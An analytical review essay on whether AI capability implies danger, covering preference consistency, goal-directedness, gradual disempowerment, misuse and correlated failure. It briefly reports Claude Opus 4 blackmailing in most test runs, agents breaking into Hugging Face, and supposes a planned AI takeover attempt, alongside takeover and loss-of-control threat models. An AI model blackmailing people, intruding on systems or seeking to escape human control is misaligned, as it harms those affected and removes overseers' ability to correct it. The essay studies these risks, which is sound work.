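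A model's choices may not reflect a single ranking. If a model picks A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, a single ranking with random noise implies that it picks A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found that seven openly available models often broke this rule. When asked whom a runaway car should kill, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

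Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model resembles a committee. Suppose three members rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. Each member is consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model could acquire such a mixture of rankings from the millions of people whose writing it learned from. However, the same method yielded almost five rankings from one model's judgements of which American city has more people. That question has a factual answer, so some of the extra rankings may reflect confusion rather than competing values. The models were also fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues found that smaller models were less consistent.

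In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman asked whether the preferences motivate anything. A single ranking again predicted the choices of seven models, with about 94 per cent accuracy on choices held back for testing. The researchers then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them what the sponsor would fund if they won. Other language models judged the work without knowing what was at stake. Work done for an outcome the model liked won 51.2 per cent of comparisons with work done for one it disliked, about what chance would produce.

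Adding an instruction to perform well produced the better piece in 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so the models could have done better without it. They also did worse work when success would fund something harmful. The stakes could therefore affect their work, but their rankings of outcomes did not. This is strong evidence against treating such rankings as goals, at least for short pieces of writing.

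Asking a model about its preferences may be a poor way to discover what guides it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain results and found that preferences inferred from those choices described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

### From a thermostat to a mining empire

Someone who says that AI systems' goals are weak or short-term accepts that the systems have goals. Grace describes a range of increasingly goal-directed systems, starting with a thermostat. A slightly more goal-directed system might also open and close the windows. A system far along the range takes every worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so it rebuilds the house, buys research and eventually runs a vast mining empire.

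Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without being a perfect maximiser. Perfect maximisation would take an impossible amount of computation, so every real system, including people, is at best a pseudo-agent. Humans may not be very close to perfect maximisation, but she thinks they are close enough to be alarming.

Useful systems could be much more like the thermostat. Grace imagines one made of a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north." It might tidy a house reliably without ever searching for a new way to do it. If somebody blocked the hallway and no rule covered that, it would fail. It would also have no tendency to become more goal-directed, because none of its rules would lead it to reason about improving itself.

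The argument that goals lead to catastrophe requires a system that looks for other ways to reach its goal when people block it, which neither the thermostat nor the tidying robot does. Grace points out that we don't know how strong the pressures towards goal-directedness are, or how much goal-directedness would cause a disaster. Showing that some pressure exists doesn't show that it is strong enough to make a system that goal-directed.

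Commercial pressures also push both toward and away from goal-directed systems. A goal-directed system saves its user from deciding what to do at each step. But if the user can't say exactly what they want, a system that pursues their instructions too single-mindedly will do things they dislike. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to settle on a moderate level of goal-directedness, though probably higher than is good for society, because some side effects will harm people other than the user.

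Goals can also be too short-term to justify a takeover. As Grace says, someone who cares only about winning a timed game of chess shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. A system with short-term goals can still do harm, though. The agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently had only a short-term aim.

METR's tests show that AI systems are also taking on longer tasks. A customer who wants a year-long project done will want a system that keeps the same aim for a year, so it is hard to rely on goals staying short-term. However, a year-long aim is still far from an interest in the distant future.

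### How hard do models try?

A system that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured the difference:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

A result of 1 means that the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement had a random error. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model measured a single block when that was its only task, and calculated how tall its towers would be on average if it measured just as accurately while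 building. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, a model's measuring ability would allow an average of 17, and its actual towers average 16.5. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75.

Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, one action in five went wrong at random and extracts from Wikipedia appeared as distractions. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

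Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then went ahead after measuring each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and the models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks.

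A test of ability alone would therefore have overestimated what most of these models would do. Some arguments from capability make the same mistake, because they assume that a system able to take control would use its full ability to do so. But developers have reasons to make models try harder, since customers pay for finished work. The researchers tested models from early 2025 or before, and they left out models that reason at length before answering because those models often invented the results of their own actions. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

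The experiment also measured only how hard the models pursued a goal in their instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have given the models other aims, such as keeping answers short, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. A model could therefore get a low score because it was successfully pursuing one of those aims instead.

### Systematic errors and random ones

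A system that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in a consistent way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore asked how much of a model's error is systematic and how much is random. They gave the same questions to a model many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. A clock that is always ten minutes fast has only bias. One that is ten minutes fast half the time and ten minutes slow the other half is right on average, so it has only variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first clock and 1 for the second.

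They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. A model's longer attempts at a question were also more incoherent than its shorter attempts at the same question, although their accuracy was similar, so the difficulty of the questions does not fully explain the pattern.

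Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were about as incoherent as smaller models' errors, or more so. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

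This is evidence against the idea that models automatically become coherent maximisers as they improve. It is weaker evidence about whether they will have bad goals, because a wrong answer to a science question usually comes from a lack of knowledge. Hägele and colleagues also think their tasks rewarded roughly the right things. They expect that systematic error could come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing.

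The measure also treats rare misbehaviour as random, however well organised it is. Suppose we score each run as 1 if a model misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't, and the model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs. With squared errors, the total error is *p*, bias² is *p*² and variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. Claude Opus 4's blackmail in 96 per cent of runs would score 0.04, which counts as almost entirely systematic. But a system that attempted a carefully planned takeover in one run out of 100 would score 0.99, even though one attempt might be enough.

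Averaging several answers makes a model's errors more coherent, because the random part cancels out. Hägele and colleagues note that this is hard to do with actions in the world, since people often can't undo an action and try again.

### Building systems without goals

Even if goals are dangerous, people may be able to get most of the benefits of AI without them. In a 2019 report, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services, each with a limited task. One service might design a bridge and another might check the design for weaknesses, while people decide whether to build it. Together, the services could do everything people want from a superintelligent agent, though none would have goals for the world as a whole.

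Bengio and colleagues propose "Scientist AI", a single system that would be highly intelligent but wouldn't act. It would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities. They describe agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and the range of actions a system can take. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be very intelligent but can barely affect the world. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have as little goal-directedness and as narrow a range of actions as possible.

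A system that only makes predictions can still affect what it predicts. For example, a published election forecast may change how people vote, so a system that learned to make its forecasts come true could steer elections. Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI that would answer as if it didn't exist or couldn't influence events, and whose training objective wouldn't depend on what happens in the world. They expect more computing power to make the system safer, because its predictions would get closer to the one correct set of probabilities. Their paper is a research plan, so these are mostly claims about a system that nobody had built.

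If some people keep building or using agents, Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that competition would turn tools into agents. A tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, so a company that lets its system act directly will be faster and need fewer staff. He also thought that agents would become more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own experiments can learn more than one limited to the data people give it. In 2022, Grace imagined a future in which most customers wanted systems that turned one thing into another, such as a description into a picture, and few wanted systems that tried to bring about outcomes. According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading companies were concentrating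 on agents by 2025, which fits Gwern's prediction better than Grace's scenario.

Gwern's argument doesn't show that agents will win everywhere, since laws and customers can favour caution. Commercial nuclear reactors would be cheaper without containment buildings, but regulators require them. Bengio and colleagues think companies and countries will need to coordinate globally to escape this competition, and hope that a safe way to get many of AI's benefits would make agreement easier.

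They also admit that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A user would ask it what to do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, tell it what happened and ask again. A simple program could do the asking and pass each answer to other software to carry out. Scientist AI would still have no goal of its own, but it would supply the intelligence for a larger system that had one.

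## Can a more capable system without goals of its own still endanger people?

A system that only answers questions can still do harm. Users may misuse its answers to cause harm, institutions may delegate so many decisions to it that they can't take them back, or many people may trust the same wrong answer. In each case, greater capability could add to the danger even if any goals involved belong only to the people and organisations using the system.

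### Letting the better decider decide

If AI systems make better decisions than people do, people may hand over so many decisions that they lose control of the future. According to AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, people might hand decisions over because the systems think more clearly, or only because the systems are cheaper or faster.

Another premise of the argument is that AI systems will manipulate the situation to take over decisions nobody gave them. A system without goals has no reason to do that, so in its case the argument depends on which decisions people willingly hand over.

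The main objection is that people already use software that far outperforms them and haven't lost control to it. Drivers, for example, let a navigation app pick the route to a destination they chose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that humans routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

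Users can also compare systems and replace the bad ones. AI Impacts suggests that making AI systems compete for users could protect people, much as competition for customers restrains companies. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, gives a reason for doubt. She imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He can't tell from interviews and references which applicants would act in his interests. But the child's problem is that some applicants intend to cheat him, so the analogy works better for systems with goals than for systems without them.

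Delegating to a system without goals of its own is dangerous only if something else pushes society in a bad direction and stops people from changing course.

### Getting what people can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected machine learning to improve the pursuit of measurable goals much faster than the pursuit of what people care about. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, and trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to use trial and error to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants.

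Police who want fewer reported crimes, for example, can prevent crime or discourage people from reporting it, and a system that searches for whatever lowers the number may find ways to suppress complaints. Christiano expected people to fix such problems for a while by choosing better measures. Eventually the fixes would become too complicated for human reasoning, and people would have to find them by trial and error too. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer for a while.

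In this part of Christiano's account, the goals are those that institutions already have, such as profit and low crime figures. AI lets institutions keep improving these measures long after the measures have stopped tracking what people wanted.

### The economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because they need people to do the work. This need is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI replaces human labour and thought, much of the incentive for these systems to serve people disappears.

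In the economy, people earn money by working and spend it on what they want. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of the United States' GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved to others, but AI might be able to do nearly every task. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose to competitors that didn't. People would stop training for jobs that seemed about to disappear, which would speed up the shift to AI. In the milder version of this future, people live well on investments or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

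Culture has always needed people to carry it, so a belief that ruined the community holding it tended to die out too. This limited how harmful beliefs could become. If AI systems create and spread most culture, that limit may no longer apply. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

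States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wants a skilled workforce and a motivated army has a reason to provide schools and political rights, and even a dictator needs guards who might refuse an order. Those reasons weaken if taxes come mainly from AI businesses and machines do the policing. Elections could continue even while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law was.

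The closest historical evidence comes from rentier states, which fund themselves with oil or similar income and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. This supports the mechanism, but the outcome isn't inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes its citizens heavily.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to correct problems in the economy can simply move those problems to the state. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people can still buy what they need, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

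*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how people could lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen, and each could do exactly what its user asked. The process depends instead on the goals of competing firms and governments, and on AI capable enough to make human work unnecessary.

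### Everyone, or everyone else?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an informal reply, accepts much of this but disputes who would lose control. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, competition between copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would also decide which cultural products sell. The likely result is an extreme concentration of power, with a small group of people still in charge.

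The reply questions why the few dozen leaders of the most powerful countries and AI companies would keep competing until they themselves lost control, when truthful AI advisers could warn them. Its guess is that the disempowerment of all humans despite a solution to the technical problem of alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent.

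This is a strong argument about the few dozen, but it offers little reassurance to the other eight billion people. The reply also describes how even the few might go wrong. Customers may prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. Companies would then sell such systems, and people who wanted unwelcome truths would become a shrinking minority.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models the relationship between humans and AI as a bargain over resources. If the AI is only a tool, the other party to the bargain is the people who control it. Suppose they care nothing for everyone else and could produce a fraction θ of their full output without them. A division of resources that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only if

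θ < 1 − m

Here m is the share of resources that everyone else must receive to keep human labour and institutions going and to leave people as well off as they were before AI. If m is 10 per cent, the controllers gain from keeping people involved as long as they could produce less than 90 per cent as much alone. Above that point, the controllers would have more for themselves if they excluded people.

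This condition doesn't depend on the AI's productivity, which could rise a thousandfold without ending the bargain, provided that the controllers still needed other people as much as before. Mohseni assumes, but doesn't claim to have proved, that more capable AI will depend less on people. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, argues that there may be well-paid work for most people even if AI is better at everything, because the amount of AI is limited. He allows an exception if energy can be turned into more computing, since it might then be profitable to starve people to make more AI.

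People who aren't needed may still have leverage if they can do damage. In the same example, with θ = 1, they stay as well off as before only if they can threaten to destroy more than 10 per cent of the controllers' output. Capability does matter directly here, because the same damage is a smaller fraction of output as output grows.

### Could people take the decisions back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to their societies, and some resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers have used strikes and collective bargaining to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely. The European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist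 Party's control over the economy could both slow or redirect the spread of AI.

The scenario leaves out resistance, which is a serious omission. But strikes, the best-known form of resistance, work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. Protest would therefore be most effective early on, when the harm is hardest to see.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of corporation for AI agents, responds to concerns about gradual disempowerment by arguing that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to keep the vote but lose most of its effect, so it is disputed whether these powers would be enough.

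In an interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP (2021), Christiano gave several reasons why people might be unable to reverse a shift to automated systems. They would have no alternative to the system, it could stop them, and almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose going back. By "everyone" he mostly meant machines, so the last reason assumes that machines have preferences. Only the lack of alternatives clearly applies to systems without goals. A country that hasn't trained a surgeon for 30 years can't return to human surgery in a month, whether or not its machines have goals. But it could start training surgeons again, so the loss would be permanent only if competition, or the people who benefit from the arrangement, kept preventing it.

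### People who let a chatbot judge for them

The best evidence on how people hand over judgement to AI concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. In some conversations, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, apparently sent them, and came back for more.

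Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. There were signs that users' beliefs had actually become distorted in 0.048 per cent, and that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because a user who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot. Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

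Users gave the riskier conversations more approval than average. This weakens the objection that users can compare systems and replace the bad ones, since users who choose what they like may reward behaviour that undermines their judgement. Among conversations that received user feedback, the share with moderate or severe risk also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

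The study looks at harm to individual chatbot users, so it doesn't test gradual disempowerment itself, which involves changes such as governments no longer needing taxpayers. Sharma and colleagues accept that Kulveit's scenario is more permanent and structural. Anthropic employees also led this study of their company's own product, and an AI did the rating. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is less impressive on a scale with only four levels.

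### Novices in a biology laboratory

When someone misuses an AI system, they supply the goal and the system makes them more capable of achieving it. A system with no goals of its own would help them as well as any other, provided it answered their questions.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI gives beginners laboratory skills that someone could misuse. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups: 77 could use leading language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

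Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, but this difference was just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

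So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence of no effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time. The AI group also got further through almost every step, even when its members didn't finish. And the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

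Language models were already outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Yet participants in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks. So a system can do very well on tests without giving its user much practical ability. Models have improved a lot since then, so the trial is a poor guide to what beginners could do with the systems of late 2026. It also doesn't measure how much AI helps a trained biologist.

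Even a large gain in ability wouldn't settle how much harm follows. AI Impacts points out that inventing a catastrophic technology doesn't make its use highly likely. The expected number of successful attacks is

people who try × average chance that an attempt succeeds

If ten people attempt an attack in a year and each has a 5 per cent chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.5. Making success 1.4 times as likely raises that number to 0.7. If nobody tries, it stays at zero. AI could also lead more people to try by making an attack look feasible, but the trial didn't study motives.

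### When everyone trusts the same system

An AI system can make errors at scale without having a harmful goal. In its argument about powerful black boxes, AI Impacts says errors are more likely with AI than with other technology because of how developers make it. Engineers have mostly built technology by understanding how it works, whereas AI developers start with a random system and adjust it repeatedly until it behaves as they want.

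AI Impacts also gives two objections. People have long used and improved living things, such as crops, without understanding them in depth. And a greater chance of errors doesn't mean that any error would be large enough to threaten humanity.

Greater capability adds to the danger mainly because it leads people to rely on the system. Suppose 1,000 electricity companies each use different control software, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious failure this year. About ten will fail, and the rest can help them. If all 1,000 use the same software, with a 1 per cent chance of a fault that affects every company, the average number of failures is the same, but if the fault occurs, all 1,000 will fail at once and none will be able to help the others.

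Even simple software can cause widespread disruption when it fails. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. People repaired the damage because they still knew how to run the systems without the update.

Comparing and replacing systems works well against frequent errors, because users notice them, but poorly against a rare fault that all the available systems share. Christiano described a "correlated automation failure", in which a war or cyberattack pushes many automated systems outside the conditions they were trained for, and each failure makes the others worse. He warned that if people are good at correcting small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to alert them.

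However, Christiano also explained that, unlike after an ordinary accident, people in his scenario would face powerful systems that seek influence and that they probably couldn't remove. Those systems have goals. Systems without goals could still kill a great many people, and conceivably everyone, through a shared error, but they wouldn't try to stop any survivors from rebuilding.

### Do these cases rescue the argument from capability?

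On one reading, greater capability adds to the danger through delegation, misuse and error as well as through misaligned goals, so a critic who rules out one of these paths leaves the others open. It could be reasonable to expect danger from a vastly superior system without knowing which path the harm would take. Delegation fits this reading best, because people hand over decisions to the AI because it is superior. Delegation could also lead to the conclusion of the second species argument, that humans lose control, without any conflict between humans and AI.

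On the other reading, these are further mechanisms, and each needs its own evidence because a capable AI could exist without the conditions they require. Delegation leads to disempowerment only if people stop being needed and can't reverse the change. Misuse requires someone who wants to cause a catastrophe, and a human remains in control of the weapon. Error at scale requires many people to depend on systems that fail together.

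The second reading fits the biology trial better. Before it began, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but the trial found no clear difference between the groups. Someone who argues from capability can reply that the models of 2025 weren't good enough. That may be right, but checking it would require repeating the trial with newer models, which would test a particular path from ability to harm.
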